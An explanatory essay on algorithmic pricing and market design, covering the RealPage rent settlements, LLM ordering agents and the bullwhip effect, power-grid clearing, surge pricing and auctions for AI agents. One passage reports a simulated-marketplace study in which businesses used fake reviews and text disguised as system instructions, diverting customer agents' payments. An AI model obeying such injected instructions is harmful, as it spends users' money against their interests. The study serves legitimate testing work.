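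Calder-Wang and Kim did not see the code and do not know how joint-profit rents might have come about. They could have arisen without anyone deliberately programming them. In the two-shop strawberry market, a shop that raises its price by a dollar alone loses two crates of sales, but if both shops raise their prices together, each loses only one. A program that learned from days when the prices moved together would estimate the loss at one crate, so it would recommend 7 dollars even if its objective was a single shop's profit. Sharing information can also change prices without collusion, and Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are trying to separate the two effects in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026).

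### How many landlords have to follow?

RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the US market for commercial software that prices apartments, but many landlords use no such software. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, RealPage's programs cover about 10% of all rentals in US metropolitan areas, 21% of those in buildings with five or more apartments, and over 30% in buildings with 20 or more. Among districts in the ten cities they studied, the share of apartments with pricing software ranged from 2.8% at the 5th percentile to 69% at the 95th.

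RealClearMarkets' *Why Algorithmic Pricing Rather Benefits Consumers* (2024) argues that the software cannot control rents, because at most 35% of rented apartment properties use it, even in the markets where it is most common. A larger strawberry market, with ten shops, helps to test this argument. The number of crates each shop sells is 12, minus twice its own price, plus the average price of the other nine. A crate still costs 2 dollars, so the competitive price is still 5.33 dollars. Some shops follow a program that maximises its users' joint profit, and each of the others maximises its own profit.

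| Shops following the program | Their price | Others' price | Their profit | Others' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.33 | – | 22.2 |
| 3 | 5.55 | 5.35 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 5.82 | 5.41 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 6.42 | 5.58 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| 10 | 7.00 | – | 25.0 | – |

When three of the ten shops use the program, it raises their prices by 4% and hardly affects the others. When eight use it, it raises prices throughout the market. A recommendation can therefore control a market without binding anyone, if enough sellers accept it. A 35% share is too small for that in this example, but the users' customers still pay more.

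The shops that ignore the program earn more than those that follow it, so the effort required to ignore it matters. The example leaves out the possibility that landlords also stayed with RealPage because the software helped them respond to demand.

Estimates of how often landlords accept RealPage's rent recommendations differ. RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1% of it. The Justice Department reports that, by that measure, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% within 5%. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a press report that managers accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations.

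The 5% band is too wide to show control, because the White House economists put the entire overcharge at 4% of rent. A landlord could remove all of it and still be within the band. Checking whether rents moved when RealPage changed its sold-out mode in 2022 would be more informative.

### The settlements

The Justice Department proposed its settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the main terms:

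- **Live data:** The software may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. There are two narrow exceptions. A building with less than two years of records may borrow data from another metropolitan area if its owner has no comparable building, and RealPage may make limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024.
- **Training data:** Nonpublic data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases.
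- **Geography:** RealPage's existing models may not estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. New models trained on nonpublic data may not do so for areas smaller than the country.
- **Features:** Limits on rent increases and cuts must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set its own. RealPage may not impede refusals or reward acceptance.
- **Enforcement:** A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government may extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government may end it after four.

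RealPage settled the DOJ's antitrust suit without paying damages or a financial penalty and without admitting wrongdoing, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). Renters can still sue for three times their losses, but they can't use the settlement as proof that RealPage broke the law.

LivCor, one of the landlords in the case, settled with nine states in June 2026. Under the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026), it pays $7 million, described as "not a penalty", and admits no wrongdoing. In those states, LivCor may not use other companies' nonpublic data, however old, to run or train its own pricing software. It may still use RealPage software that complies with RealPage's settlement, which allows training on older data. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 apartments, agreed to pay the same nine states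 $7 million, Courthouse News reports.

### Can public data align rents too?

Critics object that a shared program can also align rents using public data. It can read the asking rents that competing landlords post online and still advise all of those landlords. Under a later settlement with another landlord, published by the Justice Department, data are not nonpublic merely because a company sells them by subscription.

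The evidence partly supports this objection. LRO relied mainly on data its users entered, much of it from public websites, yet their rents were also more consistent with maximizing joint profit than individual profit. Some users may have obtained private information by asking competitors, so public data alone may not explain this result. In the laboratory, however, pricing agents that saw only their rivals' posted prices and their own results also kept prices high.

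Losing the private data should still make coordination harder, because asking rents do not show when a landlord privately offers an applicant a free month. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the settlement fully resolves the problem. That seems too confident, because the settlement restricts the software's data and features but leaves RealPage free to advise competing landlords with the same program. However, it lets the government inspect the code, which could show whether the program calculates each rent from the demand one landlord faces or from the demand all its users face together.

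## Automated ordering in supply networks

Ordering software sets how much a firm orders from its suppliers. Its mistakes can spread far up the supply chain, because each firm's orders are its suppliers' demand. Procter & Gamble saw this when it studied its Pampers nappies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*. Babies used nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied only moderately, but distributors' orders varied much more, and the company's own orders for materials varied more still. This was the bullwhip effect mentioned earlier, which Procter & Gamble named.

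### Ordering up to a target

A common way to automate ordering is the order-up-to rule. Each day the program compares a target with everything the firm has or is about to receive:

order = target − (stock on hand + pipeline stock − unfilled customer orders)

Pipeline stock is what the firm has ordered but not yet received. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which customers buy four units a day on average and an order takes four days to arrive. The target is 20 units, made up of 16 for expected demand over those four days and 4 as safety stock. A shop with 6 units on hand and 12 in the pipeline therefore orders 2. If it ignored the pipeline, it would order 14.

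The right safety stock depends on the cost of running out. In this example, a missing unit costs 1 a day and a spare unit costs 0.5, so it is cheapest to accept a shortage probability of 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or one third. That would require a safety stock of only 2 units, but 4 worked better in simulations because suppliers sometimes run short too.

If the stock target never changes, each order replaces exactly what the shop has sold. The supplier then sees the same swings in demand as the shop, so a fixed target does not by itself cause the bullwhip effect.

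### Four causes

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, analysed four causes:

- Forecasting: a busy week raises the forecast, so the firm orders enough to replace what it sold and to reach a higher target.
- Batching: a shop that sells ten boxes a day but orders fifty every fifth day turns steady sales into a burst followed by four days of nothing.
- Rationing: when a supplier is likely to fill only half of each order, a shop that wants 100 boxes has a reason to ask for 200. The supplier then mistakes the inflated orders for real demand.
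- Price changes: buyers stock up during a promotion and buy little afterwards.

Orders can vary more than demand even when no one is careless. Software makes frequent small orders easier to place, which should reduce batching, but companies still have a reason to batch because a half-empty truck costs nearly as much to run as a full one. A program that revises its forecast every day can also amplify changes in demand, even if it follows its formula perfectly.

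### How much a forecast amplifies demand

In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) studied how forecasting, delivery times and shared information affect the size of swings in orders. They set out the mathematics in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*.

Suppose a shop forecasts daily demand by averaging its last p days of sales, and keeps a target of L days of forecast demand, where L is the delivery time. Each day, the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest leaves it. The forecast changes by (newest − oldest)/p, and the target by L times as much. The shop orders what it has just sold plus the change in the target:

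order = newest + (L/p)(newest − oldest) = (1 + L/p) × newest − (L/p) × oldest

If one day's sales are independent of another's, the variance of the order is the sum of the two squared multipliers times the variance of demand:

order variance ÷ demand variance = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a two-day delivery time and a four-day average of demand, the variance of a shop's orders is at least 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 times the variance of its demand. The ratio will be higher if the shop also keeps re-estimating its safety stock.

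Suppose the shop normally sells 100 boxes a day and one day sells 116. The average rises by 4 and the two-day target by 8, so the shop orders 124. If the firms further up the chain use the same rule, the shop's supplier orders 136, the next firm 154 and the fourth 181. The fourth firm's order is 81 boxes above normal, though the shop's sales rose by only 16.

The bounds multiply when each firm sees only the orders of the firm below it. If all four firms see the shop's actual sales and use the same forecast, only the delivery times are added together. They total eight days after four stages, so the ratio is 1 + 16/4 + 128/16 = 13.

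| Stage | Minimum ratio, firms see only orders | Exact ratio in this example | Ratio if all firms see sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 83.1 | 13.0 |

The exact ratios are higher because the shop's orders are no longer independent from day to day. A large order tends to be followed four days later by a small one, when the busy day drops out of the average, and the next firm's forecast exaggerates that difference. (The calculation allows firms to return surplus goods free of charge. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption made little difference to their results.)

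Sharing sales data therefore helps a great deal but does not remove the effect. Averaging over eight days instead of four also helps, reducing the first-stage ratio from 2.5 to about 1.6, but the shop then takes longer to notice a lasting change in demand. More elaborate forecasting can make the effect worse. A program that also estimates a trend produces more variable orders, even when demand has no trend.

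Chen and Samroengraja (2004), in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, compared two ordering policies and found that the one with much less volatile orders often had higher costs across the supply chain. Order variance can reveal a problem, but a firm also needs to measure its costs, because steadier orders are not always cheaper.

### Language models play the Beer Game

Management students have learned about the bullwhip effect by playing the Beer Game for decades. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week they decide only how much to order. They cannot talk to one another, only the retailer sees customer demand, and goods take about two weeks to arrive. In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, and this single increase is usually enough to cause large swings in orders.

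Human players contribute to these swings by neglecting the pipeline. In John Sterman's experiment, published in 1989, they counted only 34% of it on average, according to Joo and colleagues.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to LLM agents. Holding a case in stock cost 0.50 a week, and owing a customer one cost 1.00. In the best setup, a small model from the Qwen family had a budget limit and could see current customer demand. Its average cost over 20 weeks was 652, 80% below the student teams' average of 3,207.

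A few disastrous games raised the students' average cost, even though Long and colleagues had already excluded one team whose costs reached 208,920. The median team's cost was 1,735, about 62% of which the best setup saved, and the best student team, at 695.5, almost matched that setup. GPT-5 mini without any help cost 2,142, less than the students' average but more than their median. Avoiding disasters is a real advantage, but these figures do not show that the agents order far better than a competent person.

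The agents had disasters of their own. Long and colleagues repeated a 25-week game 30 times with identical demand and instructions:

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
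| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

### The agent bullwhip

Differences between identical runs were small at the retailer and grew towards the factory. They also grew over time within each firm. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It concerns how much the same week's orders vary across repeated games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary from week to week within one game. The agent bullwhip appeared even when customers bought four cases every week, so the agents must have produced it.

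Their mathematical model explains how small inconsistencies become large ones. Suppose an agent using the order-up-to rule sets its target one unit too high today and returns to normal tomorrow. It orders one unit too many, then one too few, so a random error in the target with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the variance of the orders. Each firm further up amplifies that by at least a factor Γ, while adding errors of its own. For four firms with equally large errors, the variance at the top is at least:

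2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³)

If each target is twice the forecast and the forecast weights the latest order by 0.4, Γ is 3.4. The variance at the fourth firm is then at least 110 times σ², with no change in customer demand.

Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help, even with 100 answers per order. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents followed a poor ordering policy, for example by overreacting to unfilled orders or neglecting goods ordered but not yet received, and that taking the most common answer merely repeated that policy.

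### What made the agents more reliable

The budget limit is a guardrail, a fixed rule that blocks some of an agent's actions regardless of its reasoning. It capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped panic orders after a shortage. In the 20-week games, it cut costs by 3% to 41%, depending on the model. The experimenters knew total demand in advance, but a real firm would have to estimate it. A limit based on last year's sales could block necessary orders in a year of unusually high demand.

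Showing every agent the current week's customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%. Five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut costs by 69% for the older GPT-4o mini, but newer models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Data on stock and pipelines often made the bullwhip effect worse.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for stock data in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. When their DeepSeek and GPT agents could see the other firms' stock and unfilled orders, order variance fell in all four groups, by an average of 31% to 56%. Their agents already knew the range of customer demand, so they may have been better able to use the extra data. Firms would be wise to test each kind of data with the model they plan to use.

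Further training produced the lowest costs. Long and colleagues had the model play simulated games in groups and reinforced the orders that led to lower costs than in the group's other games. All four firms used copies of one model, which learned from all their experience. Demand in the training games was random, so the model had not simply memorised the standard demand pattern.

Long and colleagues also trained four separate models, each on its own firm's costs and experience, and these did worse than the model with no extra training. The researchers attribute the failure to the lack of a system-wide objective, but the successful version also judged each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it. The clearer difference is that the successful version was a single model that learned from every position in the chain.

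### A less favourable test

Amar (2026) ran a similar chain in *MANGO Arena* with three newer models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Each company could order at most one truckload of 60 units and could not spend more cash than it had. Customers bought about 12 units per period and did not wait for goods that were out of stock. In half of the games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

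The variance of the supplier's orders averaged between 13 and 179 times that of customer demand, depending on the model and whether there was a fire. Under the order-up-to rule, it was 41 times as high without a fire and 120 times with one, so much of the effect came from the chain itself. A rule that passed on each incoming order produced almost no amplification in normal conditions.

The LLM agents added to the problem by batching their orders. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although the game had no fixed cost per order that would justify this. Customers were barely affected, since every model filled at least 94% of demand in every game.

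The exact ratios are unreliable. Each average comes from three games of 12 periods, and one supplier's ratio rose from 8 to 134 when Amar reran Luna's games with the same demand. In the reruns, both retested models still amplified demand more than the rule that passed orders on, and DeepSeek still amplified it more than the order-up-to rule at every company.

In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests failed because its answers were cut off, and the game recorded each failure as an order of zero. A deployed system needs to distinguish a deliberate zero from a missing answer, or the supplier will mistake a technical fault for a collapse in demand.

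### A typhoon warning

An LLM agent can read a weather warning, but an ordinary ordering formula can use one only after someone turns it into a number. Joo and colleagues tested whether this ability saves money. Their supply chain had an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, with a port between the factory and the importer. On day 11, all four firms learned that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Any closure began on day 17 and lasted three days.

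A three-day closure would delay about 12 units, so at a 50% chance the expected loss was 6. In the simulations, an order-up-to program saved the most by adding only half of that, 3 units, to the importer's target. The saving was about 1% of total cost. A warning therefore offered little to gain, and every LLM chain lost by it:

| Who placed the orders | Cost in normal weather | Effect of the warning on expected cost |
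|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule, half-size buffer | 593 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

Only the increases for Opus and Sonnet were statistically significant. The comparison used ten demand patterns, one set of instructions and a low reasoning setting, so it may understate what the models can do.

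Goods took four days to arrive, so only orders placed on days 11 and 12 could pass through the port before it closed. But Sonnet placed just 27% of its extra orders on those days and kept ordering more during the closure. It also took the least account of the pipeline. In three of the four chains, retailers and wholesalers also made the mistake of stocking up, although the port did not supply them directly. The wholesaler in the Sonnet chain drained the importer's stock when the importer could not replace it.

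In normal weather, all four LLM chains ordered more steadily than their customers bought, unlike the agents in MANGO Arena. The four chains still cost 4% to 77% more than the order-up-to rule, mainly because Opus and Sonnet held too much stock. A firm that monitored only the bullwhip effect would have missed this extra cost.

A sensible division of labour would be for the language model to read the warning and estimate the probability, and for conventional code to calculate the order. The results of the experiment described earlier, on dividing a budget among AI agents, supported the same arrangement.

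### Ordering software in use

Walmart and other retailers used software to generate orders long before language models existed. Chen and colleagues worked with a large US retailer that used the kind of rule described above and expressed its target as a number of weeks of forecast demand. Firms often build in safety stock by deliberately overstating delivery times, for instance by holding enough stock for four weeks of demand when delivery takes three.

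Newer programs can learn the order quantity directly from past data. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such deep-learning method, developed by Qi and colleagues for products whose demand and delivery times both vary. The method uses the order that would have been best in hindsight, which can be calculated once sales and delivery dates are known. Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation to measure how far an LLM's orders fall short.

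Either kind of program can decide the order quantity alone, while people decide nearly everything else. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) describe today's supply chains as automated rather than autonomous, because people still write the rules, coordinate between departments and make the management decisions. They think LLM agents could take over much of that work, but they recommend starting with small trials inside strict limits. Most uses of LLMs in supply chains so far cover a single task, such as forecasting demand or suggesting an order.

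Order limits are a practical way to divide the work between a program and a human buyer. The program can place ordinary orders by itself, but orders that exceed a set size or are for overstocked products wait for the buyer's approval. The buyer then examines a few unusual orders each day instead of thousands of routine ones, which makes human override manageable.

### One owner or several

A firm that owns the whole chain can give every warehouse and factory the same sales data. In the worked example, that reduced the ratio at the fourth stage from 83 to 13. Separate firms have to agree to share the data first. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Hewlett-Packard once had to plan its printer production from resellers' orders because it could not see their sales. A reseller may have good reasons to keep those figures private, since a supplier could also learn from them how badly the reseller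 needs the next delivery.

Separate owners also have a reason to exaggerate their orders during a shortage. A retailer with ten stores can divide stock according to what each has sold, so a store manager gains little by inflating an order. A supplier serving ten independent shops may know only what they ask for, so a shop that orders more may receive more. The supplier could divide scarce goods according to past sales instead, but a shop whose demand had really grown would then lose out.

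In the typhoon simulations, when every firm using the order-up-to rule added a full buffer and the port then closed after a 70% warning, the retailer's unfilled orders fell by 42%, but the importer's rose by 36% and the chain's total costs increased. A single owner of the chain can tell the retailer not to stock up and accept a few more empty shelves there, but an independent retailer would want compensation, and the firms would need a contract specifying who pays whom when the warning proves false.

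Common ownership gives the owner the authority to share data and set one ordering policy, but it does not solve the problem unless someone uses that authority. Orders from Hewlett-Packard's printer division to the company's own chip division swung even more than the resellers' orders did. Similarly, Joo and colleagues told all their agents to minimise the cost of the whole chain, and most of the agents still hoarded.

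## Automated allocation and the design of market rules

A store's ordering program takes part in a market by sending an order and receiving whatever it is allocated. Other programs clear the market by collecting everyone's bids and offers, determining who supplies whom, and setting the price. A participant's program can only estimate its rivals' plans, while a clearing program receives every bid and applies one set of rules to them all. Whoever chooses those rules can influence the whole market without owning anything traded in it.

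### How software runs a power grid

Electricity grids have worked this way for decades. Power spreads over every available path between two places, so a power plant and its customer cannot choose which lines to use. Hogan (2019) argues in *Strengths and Weaknesses of the PJM Market Model* that a grid therefore always needs an operator to coordinate it. PJM operates the grid in a region stretching from Illinois to Washington, DC.

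Power plant operators tell PJM how much power they can supply and at what price. An optimiser then chooses the cheapest schedule that the lines can carry safely, even if a major line or plant fails. It also calculates each location's shadow price, which is the cost of supplying one more unit of power there. According to Hogan, PJM updates these prices every five minutes for over 12,000 locations.

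Suppose plants at A produce power for 20 dollars a megawatt-hour and plants at B for 50, and both have capacity to spare. Customers at B need 150 megawatts (MW), but the line from A carries only 100. The optimiser schedules 100 MW at A and 50 at B. Another unit would cost 20 at A and, because the line is full, 50 at B, so those are the two prices. This is what happens to the money each hour:

| | Megawatt-hours | Price | Dollars |
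|---|---|---|---|
| Customers at B pay | 150 | 50 | 7,500 |
| Plants at A receive | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Plants at B receive | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| The line earns | | | 3,000 |

The line earns 3,000 dollars because 100 units enter it at a price of 20 dollars and leave it at 50. If the line could carry all 150 MW, both prices would be 20 and it would earn nothing, so an owner who kept this money would have little reason to enlarge the line. PJM instead issues financial rights that pay their holders the price difference between two places. These rights are supposed to return the money to customers, but MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* reports that customers recently got back only 59.4% of what they had paid for congestion.

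PJM first tried a simpler rule. From April 1997 it used a single price for the whole region, calculated as if the lines had no limits. Suppose A had 120 MW of capacity at 20 dollars and more at 30. Without line limits, demand of 150 MW would set a single price of 30. But the line carries only 100 MW, so the operator would have to keep some 20-dollar plants off while the price was 30. Their owners could then offer customers a private deal at 25. Hogan, an advocate of locational prices, describes sellers doing this on the first hot day. The operator had to honour the deals until they endangered the grid, and after a year PJM switched to locational prices.

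Even with the right prices, a seller can abuse a strong position. If one company owns all the plants at B, it can offer power at 200 dollars instead of 50. The optimiser still has to buy 50 MW from it, so the price at B rises to 200 dollars and the company's hourly revenue rises from 2,500 dollars to 10,000. PJM therefore caps the offers of plants in this position at slightly above their estimated costs. The *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), by the market's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, rates the structure of PJM's local energy markets "Not Competitive" but the energy market's results competitive. It stresses that competitive results require effective rules of this kind.

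The software also has to carry out the rules correctly. PJM (2026) reported that the price of regulation, the fine adjustment that keeps supply and demand in balance, was 202% higher in October 2025 than its average over the previous nine months. A rule change was expected to raise the price somewhat, but an error in the clearing software added to the increase.

PJM's software is an added control layer because it leaves the plants' ownership and private contracts in place. However, its objective is public, and a federal regulator approves its rules.

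### Ride-hailing and surge pricing

A ride-hailing company also clears a market, but it chooses the objective itself. It sets the fare, picks the driver and decides the driver's share without taking bids from drivers.

Surge pricing raises fares in a district where requests outnumber free cars. Some riders then wait or take the bus, and some drivers come from elsewhere. Surge pricing can also increase the number of rides that the same drivers provide, by keeping pickup times short. Suppose 100 drivers serve a district where the average ride lasts 15 minutes. If the nearest free car is usually 5 minutes away, each trip takes 20 minutes, and the district gets 300 rides an hour. If requests increase until the nearest free car is 15 minutes away, each trip takes 30 minutes, and the district gets only 200 rides an hour.

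Evidence from Uber fits this account. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, 2015) uses the company's data to compare two busy nights in New York. After a sold-out concert, surge pricing was running and waiting times hardly changed. When a technical fault switched it off for 26 minutes on New Year's Eve, waits grew longer and far fewer requests ended in a ride. Two nights are a small sample, and Uber staff took part in the study. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) uses a model based on Uber data to compare surge pricing with uniform fares. In the model, riders gained overall from surge pricing, drivers as a group lost slightly, and the net gain was about 2% of what riders spent.

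Higher fares do not necessarily raise drivers' hourly pay. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle found that when Uber raised its basic fares in US cities, hourly earnings rose at first but returned to about their old level within eight weeks, because drivers spent more time without a passenger. Uber can also change the driver's share of the fare. Binns and colleagues (2025) studied 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers before and after Uber introduced a form of dynamic pricing that varied both fares and pay. Afterwards, drivers earned less and Uber kept a larger share. The drivers were volunteers and other conditions changed too, so the algorithm may not have caused the whole fall.

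In the electricity example, buyers pay more than sellers receive only when the line is full, and published rules determine who gets the difference. In ride-hailing, the company sets both the rider's fare and the driver's pay, and keeps the difference.

### Making honesty pay

Market design means choosing rules for bidding, matching and payment so that self-interested participants produce a wanted outcome without each having to be controlled. If the rules make honesty in each bidder's interest, as Hurwicz's incentive compatibility requires, nobody needs to inspect the bidders' software or know their motives.

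The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a grower auctions a pallet of strawberries that is worth 100 dollars to one shop.

| The shop's bid | Gain if the best rival bid is 80 | Gain if the best rival bid is 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 120 | 20 | −10 |

Bidding 100 is at least as good as any other bid in both cases. The shop's bid affects only whether it wins, and the rival's bid sets the price, so bidding lower would not reduce what the shop pays if it wins. If the winner paid its own bid, the shop would want to bid just above the highest rival bid, which it would have to guess.

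Designers of markets for AI agents like this property. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) notes that recent work on markets in which agents bid to answer users' prompts has largely favoured second-price auctions and their relatives. Its simulations suggest that first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, often waste much less than the theoretical worst case, so this simpler rule may be good enough.

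The guarantee also concerns the best strategy for a bidder, who may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that whether a language model bid truthfully depended on the model. An ascending clock auction may make the best strategy easier to see. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes an auction in which the price rises in steps and each bidder decides whether to stay in, so a shop only has to leave when the price passes 100.

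### Batch auctions against speed races

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, by price and then by time of arrival. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at 100 dollars, and news then makes it worth 101. The dealer rushes to cancel while nine fast traders rush to buy. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer loses the race nine times out of ten. Dealers cover such losses by offering everyone slightly worse prices, and each trader has a reason to pay for a faster connection.

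Budish, Cramton and Shim measured one such race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), using brief price gaps between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that track the same share index. The typical gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011 as firms spent heavily on speed, but the profit available to the fastest firm from each gap barely changed.

Their remedy was the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treats them as simultaneous and clears them at one price. The dealer usually has time to cancel. If the offer is still there when the interval ends, the nine traders have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards 101 and gives most of the gain to the dealer. Nobody has to forbid fast trading or identify predatory traders. The drawback, as Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026)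 note in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, is that prices adjust somewhat less continuously.

### Proposals for markets of AI agents

Inverso and his co-authors extend this reasoning to AI. They argue that if an exchange rewards speed races or manipulation, training each agent to behave well may not be enough, because an adaptive agent can learn what the rules reward. They propose writing a market's rules as a formal mathematical model so that designers can prove some properties before anyone trades, such as that the exchange always respects its own order of priority. They acknowledge that other properties, such as how easily traders can buy and sell, depend on how participants respond. Their paper argues a position and does not test any market, but such proofs could catch some errors in clearing software.

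*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy" in which AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how far it and the human economy can affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by default, but they would prefer to build one with some insulation, partly to keep a crash inside it from spreading. A separate currency for agents might help insulate it. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* divides permeability into six "gates", including access to finance, computing resources and the labour market, which regulators could open or close separately.

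Tomašev and colleagues suggest sharing scarce resources through auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of fairness is that nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits to bid for time on a shared computer, and Ana gets Saturday for 60 while Ben gets Sunday for 20. If Ana values Saturday at 80 credits and Sunday at 20, her own outcome is worth 80 + 40 = 120 to her, and Ben's would be worth 20 + 80 = 100. If Ben values Saturday at 50 and Sunday at 30, his own outcome is worth 30 + 80 = 110 to him, and Ana's would be worth 50 + 40 = 90. Neither prefers the other's outcome, so the division passes Dworkin's test.

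Tomašev and colleagues concede that equal budgets do not make the agents equally skilled, and they cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People without an agent would be left out. A person with a hundred fake identities could collect a hundred budgets, so the system would need to check that each account belongs to a different person.

They also propose "mission economies", in which markets reward agents for progress on a public goal such as limiting climate change. Somebody would have to measure that progress, and agents might learn to raise the measured value without advancing the goal.

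### Microsoft's experimental marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to see how AI agents trade. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents, which represented either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid.

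A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the average price was 20 dollars, a complete order bought for 18 dollars gave the customer a benefit of 40 − 18 = 22 dollars, while an order at the same price without the outdoor seating gave −18 dollars. The researchers added up these benefits and repeated each experiment five times.

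When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. They did worse when they had to find businesses through an ordinary keyword search. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 also reduced customers' total benefit, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many the search returned.

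The order in which offers arrived mattered even more. Customer agents chose the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, though by their own figures it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. A customer loses nothing by taking the first suitable offer if the offers are equally good, but this gives businesses a reason to improve their response times instead of their prices.

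Some businesses tried to manipulate the customer agents with fake awards, invented reviews, or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. Disguised instructions often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller models to the manipulative business.

These models are more than a year old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents. But order still affected language models in a later trading experiment, reported in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026). The first offer served as an anchor, and agents on the other side nearly always opened at the worst price they were willing to accept.

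A marketplace might remove part of this problem without changing the models if it held all proposals for a minute and delivered them together, as a batch auction does with orders. The leading models showed little preference for businesses near the top of a list of search results, which suggests that this could work. Batching would not address fake awards, which the marketplace would have to check for itself.

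### Do good rules make motives harmless?

The second-price auction protects the grower from a shop that acts alone, because that shop does best by bidding honestly. But the same rule makes a cartel easier to maintain. Suppose the pallet is worth 100, 80 and 50 dollars to three shops. If they all bid honestly, the first wins and pays 80. If the second agrees to stay out, the first pays only 50, and the two can share the 30 dollars saved. The second has no reason to break the deal, because to win it would have to outbid the first and pay 100 for a pallet worth 80 to it. If winners paid their own bids, the first would have to bid just over 50 to get the same saving, and the second could profitably cheat by bidding 60.

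Market designers can make collusion less profitable. In *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025), colluding bidders pay a price that does not depend on their own bids, so they cannot lower it by bidding less. The auctioneer needs information beyond the bids, which may be hard to get when pricing agents can coordinate without exchanging messages.

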